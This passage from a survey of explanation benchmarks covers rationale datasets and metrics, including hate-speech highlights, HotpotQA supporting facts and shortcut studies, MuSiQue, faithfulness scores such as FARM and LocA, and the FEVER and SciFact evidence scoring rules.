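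*Soft accuracy*, one of the proposed metrics, also works against its purpose because it can score a model higher for ignoring annotators' disagreement than for reproducing it. It multiplies the model's probability for each label by the share of annotators who chose that label, then adds the results. If two of three annotators chose "hateful" and one chose "offensive", a model that reproduces this split exactly scores 0.67² + 0.33², or 0.56, while a model that is certain of "hateful" scores 0.67. Divergence avoids this flaw because it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the annotators' votes.

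In one study, five people rated the highlights of one graded model on 40 posts, and they also disagreed. For one sarcastic post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, plausibility ratings ranged from 1 to 4 out of 5. The raters also had to judge whether the highlights reflected what had influenced the model, which people cannot see, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out.

Written explanations can convey more than highlights can. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) scores whether an explanation states a clear conclusion, quotes words that support it, identifies a protected group and is consistent across these parts. The list of protected groups can follow a given platform's policy. This makes part of the threshold for hate speech explicit, so two people who disagree about a post can at least see whether they are applying the same rule.

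### Other languages and large language models

Later datasets have extended word-level highlights to Tamil and Kannada mixed with English (DOSA, 2021), Vietnamese (ViHOS, 2023), Persian (PHATE, 2024) and Brazilian Portuguese (HateBRXplain, 2025). *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) added highlights for 6,004 Hindi, 4,492 Telugu and 6,334 English texts. Its annotators reached 61 to 80 per cent agreement at first, then annotated the data again after more guidance and reached an overall kappa of 0.81 to 0.85. The second round gives models a more consistent reference, but the extra guidance may have removed real differences of opinion along with mistakes.

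Rehman and colleagues also asked three large language models from 2024 to label the texts and list the words that justified their labels. On English, GPT-4o had a token F1 of 0.461, slightly above the 0.445 of BERT trained by HateXplain's method and explained with LIME. On Hindi, Llama 3.1 had a token F1 of 0.426, higher than any of the LIME explanations, although it labelled only 52 per cent of the texts correctly. It could often find the words that people considered hateful without judging the whole text as they did. The researchers did not calculate erasure scores for these models because the prompts returned no probabilities, so the results cover only plausibility.

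For *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted words in 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese to justify moral labels such as "harm" or "betrayal", and models had to do the same. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 detected hate speech fairly well, with F1 scores of up to 0.836. Their highlights were much longer than the annotators' and matched them less well, with an average overlap between 0.10 and 0.41 depending on the language and prompt. The two Portuguese annotators had an overlap of 0.63 after a discussion to resolve disagreements. The other three languages had only one annotator each, so Trager and colleagues could not measure agreement between annotators in those languages.

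## HotpotQA: the sentences needed to join two articles

People seldom dispute HotpotQA's answers, which are mostly names, dates and other short facts, whereas HateXplain's annotators often disagreed about the label itself. The harder question in HotpotQA is which sentences explain the answer. Yang and colleagues wanted questions that a reader could answer only by joining supporting facts, or evidence sentences, from two Wikipedia articles. Each step from one fact to the next is a *hop*, and a question that takes more than one hop is *multi-hop*.

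### Questions from pairs of articles

Yang and colleagues collected the hyperlinks in the first paragraph of every English Wikipedia article. If one article links to another, the subject of the second can act as a *bridge entity* between them. One of their example questions is when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. A reader has to identify the singer as Thom Yorke, the bridge entity, and then find his date of birth.

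Three-quarters of the paragraph pairs came from such links. The others came from 42 lists of similar things, such as high mountains, and led to comparison questions. Some comparisons need only one article. For example, anyone who reads that Iron Maiden is from the UK can answer "Which band is from the UK, Iron Maiden or AC/DC?" The researchers therefore also asked for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the two bands come from the same country.

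Crowdworkers read both paragraphs, wrote a question that required both, and marked the sentences that determined the answer. This produced 112,779 valid questions. Yang and colleagues put 18,089 mostly single-hop questions in the training set, along with 56,814 that their models answered correctly and confidently. The development set and two test sets have 7,405 questions each, all drawn from the remaining, harder questions.

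The benchmark has two settings. In the *distractor* setting, a system receives ten paragraphs: the two that the worker used (the gold paragraphs) and eight that a keyword search found for the question. In the *full-wiki* setting, it has to search the first paragraphs of more than five million articles.

### One score for the answer and the sentences

HotpotQA reports exact match and F1 for the answer, counted in words, and for the supporting facts, counted in sentences. It then combines them for each question:

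joint precision = answer precision × supporting-fact precision

joint recall = answer recall × supporting-fact recall

joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

Joint exact match is 1 only if the answer and the set of sentences are both exactly right.

In one example, the question asks for the former band of a member of Mother Love Bone who died just before the release of *Apple*. The answer is Malfunkshun. The two paragraphs contain eight sentences, and the worker marked five of them:

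| Sentence | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| 1 | *Return to Olympus* is Malfunkshun's only album |
| 2 | The band's lead singer was Andrew Wood, later of Mother Love Bone |
| 4 | Mother Love Bone was a rock band from Seattle |
| 6 | Andrew Wood was its frontman |
| 7 | Wood died days before *Apple* was due out |

Suppose a system answers "Malfunkshun" and selects sentences 1, 6 and 7. Answer precision and recall are both 1. All three sentences are among the five correct ones, so supporting-fact precision is 1 and recall is 0.6. Joint F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.6/1.6, or 0.75, and joint exact match is 0. If the system selects all five sentences but gives an answer that shares no words with "Malfunkshun", its joint F1 is 0.

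Sentences 1, 6 and 7 score 0.75 but do not support the answer, because only sentence 2 connects Wood to Malfunkshun. Sentences 1, 2 and 7 would support it almost completely, and they also score 0.75. F1 counts how many sentences match and gives no extra weight to the one that joins the two articles.

### A sentence classifier beside the answerer

The original baseline is a recurrent network that takes the question and all the paragraphs as input. One part predicts whether the answer is "yes", "no" or a span of text, and where the span starts and ends. Another part classifies each sentence as a supporting fact or not. The two parts share the network's lower layers, and the researchers trained them together.

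Sharing layers helps the model both answer questions and pick supporting sentences. Without training on supporting facts, the baseline's answer F1 fell from 58.28 to 56.19. *Identifying Supporting Facts for Multi-hop Question Answering with Document Graph Networks* (Thayaparan, Valentino and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger benefit for picking sentences. Their copy of the baseline had a supporting-fact F1 of 65.28 when trained on both tasks and 46.44 when trained only to pick sentences.

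But the answerer in this design reads all ten paragraphs, whichever sentences the classifier picks. The predictor in ERASER's hard selection, by contrast, receives only the extract. Replacing the final list of sentences with a random one would leave the HotpotQA model's answer unchanged. The supporting-fact score therefore measures plausibility, meaning agreement with crowdworkers, and a list can earn full marks even if the answerer did not rely on those sentences.

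Thayaparan and colleagues had a different aim, but their results show that the supporting-fact score cannot measure how a system reached its answer. Their system represents documents and sentences as a graph and selects supporting facts without answering the question. Its supporting-fact F1 was 68.02, higher than the baseline's 66.66.

In some later systems, the predicted answer influences the explanation. *Select, Answer and Explain* (Tu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) first filters out irrelevant documents, then predicts the answer and the supporting sentences together. The model's representation of each sentence depends partly on its scores for where the answer starts and ends, because a sentence that contains the answer is always evidence. This is a sensible way to find sentences that people would mark, but it also means that a sentence can enter the explanation because the model has already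 chosen an answer from it.

### Scores of models and people

In 2018, the baseline's supporting-fact F1 was 66.66 on the distractor development set and 40.98 in the full-wiki setting. The table gives the other main results and, for comparison, includes a system from *Locate Then Ask* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022).

| System and data | Answer F1 | Joint F1 | Joint exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
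| 2018 baseline, full-wiki development set | 34.36 | 17.73 | 2.54 |
| 2018 baseline, distractor development set | 58.28 | 40.86 | 11.56 |
| Wang and colleagues, distractor test set | 82.42 | 74.27 | 47.84 |
| Crowdworkers, 1,000 questions | 91.40 | 82.55 | 52.30 |

To obtain the human scores, Yang and colleagues gave each of 1,000 questions to at least three more workers. They treated the original worker's response as the prediction and compared it with the closest new response. Even with this generous comparison, the answer and the sentences both matched exactly for only 52.30 per cent of the questions. When the researchers compared every worker with all the others and kept the best match, the figure rose to 84.60 per cent, so some pair of workers usually agreed, although any one worker's choice was a much less reliable guide.

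Small differences in the wording of answers account for part of the gap. Yang and colleagues also found less agreement on supporting facts than on answers, and suggest that choosing supporting facts is more subjective. In the Malfunkshun example, one careful reader might mark sentence 4 because it says that Mother Love Bone was a band, while another might skip it because the question makes that obvious. A system that misses an exact match may therefore have marked the same sentences that another worker would have.

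By 2022, the best system in Wang and colleagues' comparison scored within five points of humans on joint exact match, although the two scores come from different samples. Models had learned to mark roughly the same sentences as crowdworkers, but several studies had already given reasons to doubt that they had also learned to connect the two articles.

### Questions that one paragraph can answer

Yang and colleagues examined 100 questions from the development and test sets and judged that about 6 per cent needed only one of the two gold paragraphs. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) argue in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* that whether a question needs both depends on the other paragraphs provided as well as on its wording. For example, one question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The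 reader is meant to use the film to identify Shirley Temple, then look at her career. But only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position, so a reader can find the answer without using the film.

Min and colleagues built a BERT model that reads each paragraph separately, proposes an answer from each, and keeps the one from the paragraph it rates most likely to contain an answer. It cannot combine information from different paragraphs, yet its answer F1 was 67.08 on the development set. The best score in their comparison was 69.76, on the hidden test set. When they cut each question to five words starting with its question word, the model still scored 52.13.

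People could use the same shortcut. Graduate students answered 200 bridge questions with an F1 of 87.37 when they saw all ten paragraphs. Another group saw nine, without the gold paragraph that leads to the bridge entity, and scored 82.06. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

- 27 required more than one hop.
- 35 had distractors too weak to hide the answer, as in the Shirley Temple question.
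- 26 contained redundant clues, so that part of the question was enough.
- 8 were ordinary single-hop questions.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

Comparison questions were more resistant. On those that clearly required two facts, the single-paragraph model scored 54.46, close to chance.

Two other studies from 2019 reached similar conclusions by different methods. In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) trained two models that score each sentence without seeing the others. The models picked a sentence containing the answer for 45.4 and 57.2 per cent of HotpotQA questions, against 5.4 per cent for random choice. Picking such a sentence is easier than giving the answer, and the researchers note that these results may overestimate what such models could do.

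Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found a shortcut in 26 of 50 bridge questions and tested whether models used it. One question asks what title an international football body voted to give Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. A model can answer by matching the words about the vote, without identifying the father. Jiang and Bansal added altered copies of the answer paragraph, each with a different subject and a false answer, so that the shortcut led to several candidates. The correct answer stayed the same, but the baseline's exact match score fell from 42.32 to 26.67. This is stronger evidence that models use shortcuts than the single-paragraph results, which show only that a shortcut exists.

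The same experiment gives a reason to keep supporting facts even if they do not measure faithfulness. The score of a baseline trained on them fell less, from 43.12 to 34.00. Jiang and Bansal think learning to find the first hop's evidence made the model rely less on the shortcut.

Shortcuts also mean that correct supporting facts may not show how a model found its answer. A model that answers the Shirley Temple question from her paragraph alone can still list the sentence about *Kiss and Tell*, since the question names the film. Its answer and supporting facts would both be correct, although it didn't use that sentence to find the answer.

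### Finding both facts without connecting them

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, measured how much of a model's score could come from this kind of process, which they call *disconnected reasoning*, or DiRe. A model reasons this way if it finds each supporting fact independently and never uses one to select or interpret the other. In their example, a model asked about a country that became independent when the Cold War began should get from the Cold War to 1947, and from 1947 to India. It could instead look for any fact about the Cold War and, separately, any fact about a country's independence.

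For a question with two supporting paragraphs, the test has three steps:

1. Remove the first supporting paragraph and run the model on the rest.
2. Put it back, remove the second one and run the model again.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers, and merge the two lists of supporting facts.

The model never sees both supporting paragraphs together, so it cannot connect them. If the merged output is still right, the model did not need to connect them to get the original answer. Trivedi and colleagues applied the test to XLNet, a language model from 2019. XLNet's answer F1 was 71.9, but only 17.5 points remained after they subtracted what disconnected reasoning could achieve. A much simpler recurrent network had about as many points left, so most of XLNet's advantage came from better disconnected reasoning.

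A model can identify many of the supporting facts without processing the two articles together. An XLNet model trained specifically for the test never received both supporting paragraphs at once, yet it identified supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2 and supporting sentences with an F1 of 75.7, compared with the original baseline's 66.66 for sentences. Even perfect agreement with the crowdworkers would therefore not prove that a model had joined the two articles.

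The test measures what a model can do with one paragraph missing, but the model may behave differently when both are present. Trivedi and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by also training the models briefly on the altered inputs, which changed the results little. They also checked the test on a model that reads one paragraph at a time, and it correctly attributed nearly all of that model's score to disconnected reasoning. They acknowledge that the test also penalises a model that has already learned one of the facts and connects it correctly with the other.

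They removed whole paragraphs because they found the sentence labels "too noisy" to use for altering the data. Yang and colleagues had been more positive about the labels because the sentences workers chose matched the necessary ones in all of their published examples. There were only a handful of these, and the low exact match between workers supports the more cautious view.

### Datasets that try to require every step

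Harder distractors only partly stopped models from answering questions with a single paragraph. Min and colleagues chose distractors that their single-paragraph model mistook for the source of the answer, and its F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84. After they trained the model on similar distractors, its F1 rose to 60.10. It scored 53.12 when given 500 retrieved paragraphs that included the gold ones.

Trivedi and colleagues instead changed the task by adding versions of each question with one supporting paragraph missing, which the model had to identify as not containing enough information. A model gets no credit for its answer unless it classifies every version correctly. This discourages disconnected reasoning because a model that treats the facts separately is unlikely to detect when they no longer fit together. The change reduced the answer F1 that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning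 from 59.8 to 40.7.

Other researchers built new datasets, such as 2WikiMultihopQA (2020), which has 192,606 questions. According to *ConRAG* (2026), which presents a method for multi-hop questions, some of the questions in 2WikiMultihopQA combine two relations by a logical rule, so a question can ask about someone's paternal grandfather without mentioning the father. Each question comes with ten paragraphs and with evidence in the form of triples, which link two entities by a relation.

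*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) assembled about 25,000 questions from existing single-hop ones. Two questions can form a pair if the answer to the first appears in the second. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and the second question is about who succeeded Nujoma. Crowdworkers merged the two questions into one about the first president's successor. Longer chains have three or four hops.

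Before merging a pair, the researchers used trained models to check two conditions:

- A model should fail to answer the first question without any paragraphs, so that general knowledge is not enough.
- A model should fail on the second question when the first answer is hidden, so that the second step depends on the first.

Only 26.5 per cent of the second questions passed. The researchers also kept questions, answers and paragraphs in the training set from reappearing in the test set, and gave each question 20 paragraphs with distractors from the same pool as the gold paragraphs. They then compared the three datasets, using training sets of equal size:

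| Restricted model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer F1 from one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Answer F1 from disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Supporting-paragraph F1 without seeing the question | 67.6 | 92.0 | 0.0 |

The last row is the strongest evidence against using the older datasets to test explanations. A model that is not shown the question cannot have a reason for its answer, yet it can often identify the paragraphs that people would cite. In HotpotQA, the two gold paragraphs come from linked or similar articles, while the distractors come from a keyword search, so the gold pair can stand out. When the researchers took MuSiQue's distractors from Wikipedia in general, the same kind of model scored 66.4 on MuSiQue as well.

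*Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) describes MuSiQue as providing supporting paragraphs, the simpler questions that make up each main question, and their answers. MuSiQue does not label supporting sentences, so its evidence is coarser than HotpotQA's, but it records the order of the steps, which HotpotQA does not. A model's intermediate answers can therefore be compared with the correct ones, though the model might not have used them to reach its final answer.

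### Testing whether the answer depends on the explanation

The studies of shortcuts test whether models connect facts. In *F1 is Not Enough!*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) examine whether a model's answer is related to the sentences it presents as its explanation. They inspected the outputs of two HotpotQA models and found two kinds of failure. Some answers came from what they call *silent facts*, sentences missing from the explanation, and some explanations included *unused facts*, which had no relation to the answer.

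They object that joint F1 can reward a bad explanation and punish a good one. An explanation can earn partial credit without containing the sentence where the model found its answer. If a model answers wrongly and lists exactly the sentences that misled it, its joint F1 is 0, even though the explanation could help a user notice the mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg had objected to human reference answers for the same reason.

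Schuff and colleagues propose two scores that need no human labels. The first, FARM (fact removal), deletes up to k of the sentences in the model's explanation, beginning with those it rated most relevant, and counts how many answers change. It then does the same with sentences outside the explanation:

FARM(k) = share of answers changed by deleting selected sentences / (1 + share changed by deleting unselected sentences)

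The second score, LocA (answer location), checks where the answer appears. If A is the number of answers, I the number inside the explanation and O the number outside it:

LocA = I/(A + O)

Answers that come from article titles count as neither inside nor outside, so even a model with perfect explanations may score below 1.

The researchers compared a 2019 model by Peng Qi and colleagues with two modified versions. *Select and Forget* first chooses the relevant sentences, then sets the network's representations of the others to zero before predicting the answer. The other version keeps the original architecture but adds a training penalty that depends jointly on the correctness of the answer and the explanation.

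| Score | Qi and colleagues | Select and Forget | Training penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint F1 | 52.5 | 50.7 | 49.7 |
| Answers changed by deleting selected sentences | 77.1% | 86.1% | 81.7% |
| Answers changed by deleting unselected sentences | 16.4% | 13.9% | 11.4% |
| FARM(4) | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| LocA | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

For the original model, FARM(4) is 0.771/1.164, or 0.66. Nearly a quarter of its answers stayed the same after up to four sentences were deleted from its explanation. The model ranks first on joint F1 but last on both new scores.

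FARM is the closest of these scores to a faithfulness test. It resembles ERASER's comprehensiveness, except that it counts changed answers, and it too can miss a sentence whose evidence appears twice. LocA is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a system could ensure a good score by answering first and then adding to its explanation the sentence that contains the answer.

Select and Forget does not guarantee faithfulness either. The network processes the whole context before it discards the unselected sentences, so the representations it keeps may already include information from the discarded ones. This may be why deleting the selected sentences left 14 per cent of its answers unchanged.

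Schuff and colleagues also tested the explanations on 40 people. Each saw 25 questions with either one model's answers and explanations or the correct ones, and judged whether each answer was right. The share of correct judgements was about 11 per cent higher with the training penalty than with the original model, and about 9 per cent higher with Select and Forget. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers.

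FARM(4) and LocA ranked the models in the same order as participants' success at rejecting wrong answers did, while answer F1 ranked them in the opposite order. Joint F1 was among the scores that agreed least with the human results. This supports the claim that F1 is a poor guide to usefulness, but the study ranked only three models. Two unrelated scores would rank three models in the same order one time in six, and the researchers compared many pairs of scores, so some of the matches may be due to chance. The study tested how useful the explanations were, not how faithful.

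### HotpotQA in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use HotpotQA, but often score only the answers. *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (2026) has GPT-5-mini decide whether each answer agrees with the reference. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise scores the final answer on MuSiQue, using exact match, although the dataset also provides the intermediate steps.

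Others keep the supporting facts. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) generates practice tasks for AI research agents. In one, the agent builds a HotpotQA system that is scored mainly by joint F1. *XHotpotQA* (2026) tests multi-hop questions across languages. Its best system had an answer F1 of 51.62 but a joint F1 of 40.49, a gap that would not have been visible from the answer score alone. The paper also acknowledges that a system may find a correct chain of evidence that the labels omit, and proposes that future versions accept such chains or test whether the selected sentences imply the answer.

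*Compiled Memory* (2026) shows that a large language model's answers can also improve while its explanations get worse. It revises the instructions of an agent that runs on GPT-4o, using lessons from earlier attempts. When the lessons covered only how to find the answer, answer F1 rose and supporting-fact F1 fell, so the researchers had to add lessons about selecting sentences. The paper calculates joint F1 by multiplying the two F1 scores instead of using the official formula, so its joint F1 is not directly comparable with earlier results. For example, if an answer has precision 0.5 and recall 1, and the selected sentences have precision 1 and recall 0.6, the product is 0.50 and the official score is 0.55.

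Some projects use the supporting facts without asking for an answer, or to evaluate another kind of output:

- *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) has a language model rate how useful each sentence is as a supporting fact.
- *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs* (2026) trains one model to highlight passages for another. The highlights reached an F1 of up to 0.78 against the supporting facts, although the highlighter had never trained on them.
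- *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026) measures how many of the supporting documents an answer cites. This is recall only, so citing all ten paragraphs would earn full marks. A separate score, which it calls faithfulness, checks whether the cited documents support each sentence of the answer, not whether the model used them.

Language models can now answer some HotpotQA questions from memory, without reading any paragraphs, because the questions come from Wikipedia, which is also common training material. *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a proposal for how websites could supply text to AI systems, tests a model on a version of HotpotQA with all the retrieved text removed. The model got nothing right when the prompt told it to use only the text provided, but its correctness score was 0.67 when the researchers asked for its best guess. Some of those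 guesses may have been lucky, since many comparison questions offer only two possible answers, but the zero was clearly a poor measure of what the model had memorised.

A model that remembers the answer can still get a perfect joint F1 by picking out the sentences that support it. Those sentences would be convenient rationales. Searching the training data for copies of the questions would not reveal the problem, because a model can learn the necessary facts from ordinary text without having seen the test. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that search the web, makes this point about benchmarks in general.

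*RECON* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over long documents, therefore tested three language models on all 1,604 of its questions without the documents. It removed any question that at least two models answered correctly and kept 1,414 for the evaluation. MuSiQue's filter had used the same idea with the much weaker models of 2021. Either filter can remove only questions that its own models can answer, so a later model may answer some of the remaining questions from memory.

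## SciFact: evidence sentences for scientific claims

SciFact's annotators recorded each separate set of sentences they found in a scientific abstract that justified accepting or rejecting a claim. Two of the benchmark's four scores give full credit for finding just one of these sets. HotpotQA, in contrast, has one official list of supporting facts per question, so a system loses points for choosing other sentences that justify the answer equally well.

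### Claims written from citations

SciFact has 1,409 claims and 5,183 abstracts, mostly from biomedicine. Wadden and colleagues started with articles from journals such as *Nature*, *Cell* and the *BMJ*, then collected sentences from later papers that cited them. Annotators rewrote these sentences as claims, each about a single finding. For example, one sentence recommends further studies of a signalling pathway and mentions in passing that another pathway, IL-6, plays a major role in a heart disease. Annotators rewrote it as "IL-6 signaling plays a major role in atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease."

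The annotators did not see the cited abstract while writing the claims, so they could not copy its wording. But FEVER's annotators wrote claims from sentences in the same Wikipedia articles that were later used as evidence.

A citing sentence normally agrees with the article it cites, so this method yields almost no claims that the article refutes. An expert therefore negated some claims, usually by reversing the direction of an effect. For example, a high microerythrocyte count "protects against severe anemia" in one claim and "raises vulnerability to severe anemia" in its negation. The expert skipped any claim that could only be negated with an obvious word like "not", because a model might learn to rely on that word instead of the evidence.

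Other annotators labelled each pair of a claim and an abstract it cited as "supports", "refutes" or "no info". They found evidence in 63 per cent of the abstracts. The finished dataset has 556 supported claims, 337 refuted ones and 516 without evidence. These labels describe how one abstract relates to a claim. Deciding whether the claim is true would take a systematic review of the literature.

### Minimal and alternative rationales

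Whenever annotators labeled an abstract "supports" or "refutes", they also had to mark every rationale in it. A rationale is a minimal set of sentences that an expert, reading them in the context of the abstract, would judge to imply or contradict the claim.

About 94 per cent of the rationales are a single sentence, and the rest are two or three. About 45 per cent of the abstracts with evidence contain more than one rationale. For example, one claim is that antibiotics weaken resistance to the bacterium *Clostridium difficile* by changing the gut microbiome. The annotators marked two sentences in the abstract as separate rationales, one stating the claim directly and the other reporting that the changes favour the bacterium's growth.

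Other annotators repeated the work on 232 claim-abstract pairs, and Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for labels and 0.71 for rationale sentences. The sentence figure doesn't measure whether annotators grouped the sentences in the same way. If one annotator marked sentences 5 and 6 as two alternative rationales and another marked them as a single rationale, they would count as agreeing perfectly, even though SciFact's scores treat the two cases differently.

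### FEVER's evidence rule

SciFact adapted its scoring from FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). The full FEVER dataset has 185,445 claims, and a system has to label each claim and search Wikipedia for evidence. The *FEVER score* is the share of claims for which the label is correct and the system's sentences include at least one complete set of evidence. Claims labeled "not enough info" need no evidence.

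For example, the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the US needs two evidence sentences, one that places the riots in Los Angeles County and one that identifies this county as the most populous. A system that returns only one of them gets no credit. If a claim has several alternative sets of evidence, any one set is enough.

Requiring one set instead of all of them makes sense because the annotators missed a lot of evidence. Thorne and colleagues compared the annotators' evidence with that of experts who had no suggested time limit and could search all of Wikipedia. The annotators had a precision of 95 per cent but a recall of 72 per cent. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, an expert listed 34 sentences of evidence. This is further reason to doubt DeYoung and colleagues' assumption, made for ERASER, that FEVER's rationales are complete.

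The rule also barely penalises padding, since a system can return up to five sentences and needs only one complete set of evidence among them. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of a competition in which the third-placed system had an evidence precision of 24 per cent and a recall of 85 per cent. Its FEVER score was 61.58, ahead of 57.36 for the fourth-placed system, which had a precision of 92 per cent and a recall of 50 per cent. Some of the sentences counted as wrong may have been good evidence that the annotators had missed. Volunteers who checked the systems' sentences for 618 claims found 308 new sets of evidence.

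A system that answers "not enough info" every time gets a FEVER score of 33.33, because the test set has equal numbers of each label. Nine of the 24 entries in the results table scored lower. SciFact instead calculates F1 only over abstracts with evidence, so a system that never finds any evidence scores 0.

### SciFact's four scores

SciFact has two scores for abstracts and two for sentences. Each is an F1 score calculated over all the claims together.

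- *Abstract, label only* counts an abstract if it contains evidence and the system gives it the correct label.
- *Abstract, label and rationale* also requires the chosen sentences to include at least one complete rationale. The system may choose no more than three sentences.
- *Sentence, selection only* counts a sentence if it belongs to a rationale and the system chose every other sentence of that rationale too. The system must have labelled the abstract "supports" or "refutes", but the label can be wrong.
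- *Sentence, selection and label* also requires the correct label.

Suppose an abstract has two rationales, {2} and {5, 6}, and a system gives the correct label and chooses sentences 2, 5 and 9. The abstract counts as correctly rationalised because the system chose all of {2}. At sentence level, only sentence 2 counts. Sentence 5 does not count because the system did not also choose sentence 6, and sentence 9 is in neither rationale. One of the three chosen sentences counts, so precision is 1/3. The annotators marked three sentences (2, 5 and 6), so recall is also 1/3.

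The table compares this with other choices for the same abstract, all with the correct label.

| Sentences chosen | Correctly rationalised? | Sentence precision | Sentence recall | Sentence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 9 | Yes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Yes | 1 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| 5, 6 | Yes | 1 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| 2, 5, 6 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At abstract level, adding irrelevant sentences doesn't lower the score as long as the system selects no more than three in total. If the abstract has nine sentences, 34 of the 84 ways to choose three include sentence 2 or both 5 and 6, so a system choosing at random would find a complete rationale 40 per cent of the time.

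A system's sentence scores drop if it selects sentences that aren't evidence, but they also drop if it gives only one of several sufficient justifications. Sentence 2 is a complete justification by SciFact's definition, yet a system that selects only this sentence gets an F1 of 0.50. To get full marks, it has to select the sentences in every alternative justification, even though one justification is enough.

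SciFact's sentence scores improve on HotpotQA's in one respect, since they give no credit for part of a rationale. Under HotpotQA's scoring, the system in the Malfunkshun example earned most of the credit for its supporting facts without the sentence that connected them.

### A labeller that sees only the chosen sentences

Wadden and colleagues' baseline, VeriSci, follows the design of ERASER's BERT-to-BERT pipeline and has three stages:

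1. A keyword search retrieves the three abstracts most similar to the claim.
2. A selector reads the claim with one sentence at a time and keeps each sentence that it rates above a threshold.
3. A separate labeller reads the claim and the chosen sentences, then outputs a label. If the selector chose nothing, the label is "no info".

The selector and the labeller are both versions of RoBERTa, a refinement of BERT. Unselected sentences in the abstract can affect the label only by influencing which sentences the selector chooses, a restriction that HotpotQA's baseline does not guarantee.

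The two models also train separately, the selector on human rationales and the labeller on the sentences in those rationales. They therefore cannot develop a private code like the full stop and comma in the earlier example of label encoding.

Even with this guarantee, if the selector passes on three sentences, the labeller may use only one of them. It can also use knowledge that appears in none of them. For example, one claim is that the drug rapamycin slows ageing in fruit flies, and the evidence is that feeding it to adult *Drosophila* extends their lives. The labeller must already have learned that *Drosophila* is a fruit fly, so the chosen sentence is only part of the reason for the label.

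A strict separation also conflicts with SciFact's definition of a rationale, which lets the expert read the sentences in context. One refuted claim is that diets low in saturated fat harm infants' development. According to the evidence sentence, children "in the intervention group" developed at least as well as the others. To learn that this group ate the low-fat diet, a reader needs the rest of the abstract, which the expert can use but VeriSci's labeller can't.

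*A Paragraph-level Multi-task Learning Model for Scientific Fact-Verification* (Li, Burns and Peng, 2020) gave up some of the separation to solve this problem. Its model, ParagraphJoint, processes the claim and the whole abstract together, then passes only its representations of the chosen sentences to the labeller. As in Select and Forget, the HotpotQA model, those representations may already contain information from the discarded sentences. On development claims with the correct abstracts supplied, ParagraphJoint's F1 for abstracts with label and rationale was 73.3, compared with 71.6 for VeriSci. When the systems had to find the abstracts, the scores were 59.9 and 50.0, but part of that larger gap is explained by ParagraphJoint's training on more irrelevant abstracts.

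The separate design could still be improved. Pradeep, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific Claim Verification with VERT5ERINI*, kept VeriSci's stages but replaced each model with T5, a much larger language model. This system scored 81.7 in Li and colleagues' comparison on the supplied abstracts.

SciFact scores all three systems the same way. None of its scores involves deleting a sentence to see whether the label changes, so they cannot show that VeriSci's sentences constrain its label more strictly than ParagraphJoint's do.

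### Results from 2020

The table gives F1 scores on the 300 test claims. The system trained on FEVER has the same design as VeriSci but was not trained on SciFact.

| System and setting | Abstract: label | Abstract: label and rationale | Sentence: selection | Sentence: selection and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSci, abstracts given | 74.7 | 72.7 | 69.4 | 60.6 |
| Trained on FEVER, abstracts given | 66.3 | 51.8 | 43.8 | 37.2 |
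| VeriSci, abstracts to be found | 47.4 | 46.5 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
| Trained on FEVER, abstracts to be found | 48.2 | 36.4 | 32.5 | 26.9 |

Finding the right abstracts was a large part of the task. VeriSci's abstract-level F1 for label and rationale together was 72.7 when it was given the abstracts and 46.5 when it had to find them.

Requiring a rationale lowered VeriSci's abstract score by only one or two points, because the scoring rule is lenient and a system that labels a claim from the sentences it selects seldom gets the label right when those sentences are irrelevant. But the requirement greatly changed the comparison between the two systems. When they had to find the abstracts themselves, their scores for labels alone were almost equal, at 47.4 and 48.2. When a rationale was also required, VeriSci led by 10 points.

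Wadden and colleagues also asked a medical student to write 36 claims about COVID-19 and judge what VeriSci found for them. The student considered the response plausible for 23 claims, meaning that at least half of the abstracts had a reasonable label and rationale. For some of these claims, VeriSci found both supporting and refuting evidence, which never happens in SciFact.

### Evidence sentences that a model can guess

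Wadden and colleagues trained one selector without showing it the claims, so it could learn only what evidence sentences tend to look like. On development abstracts known to contain evidence, it picked evidence sentences with an F1 of 60.5, compared with 72.1 for a selector that saw the claims.

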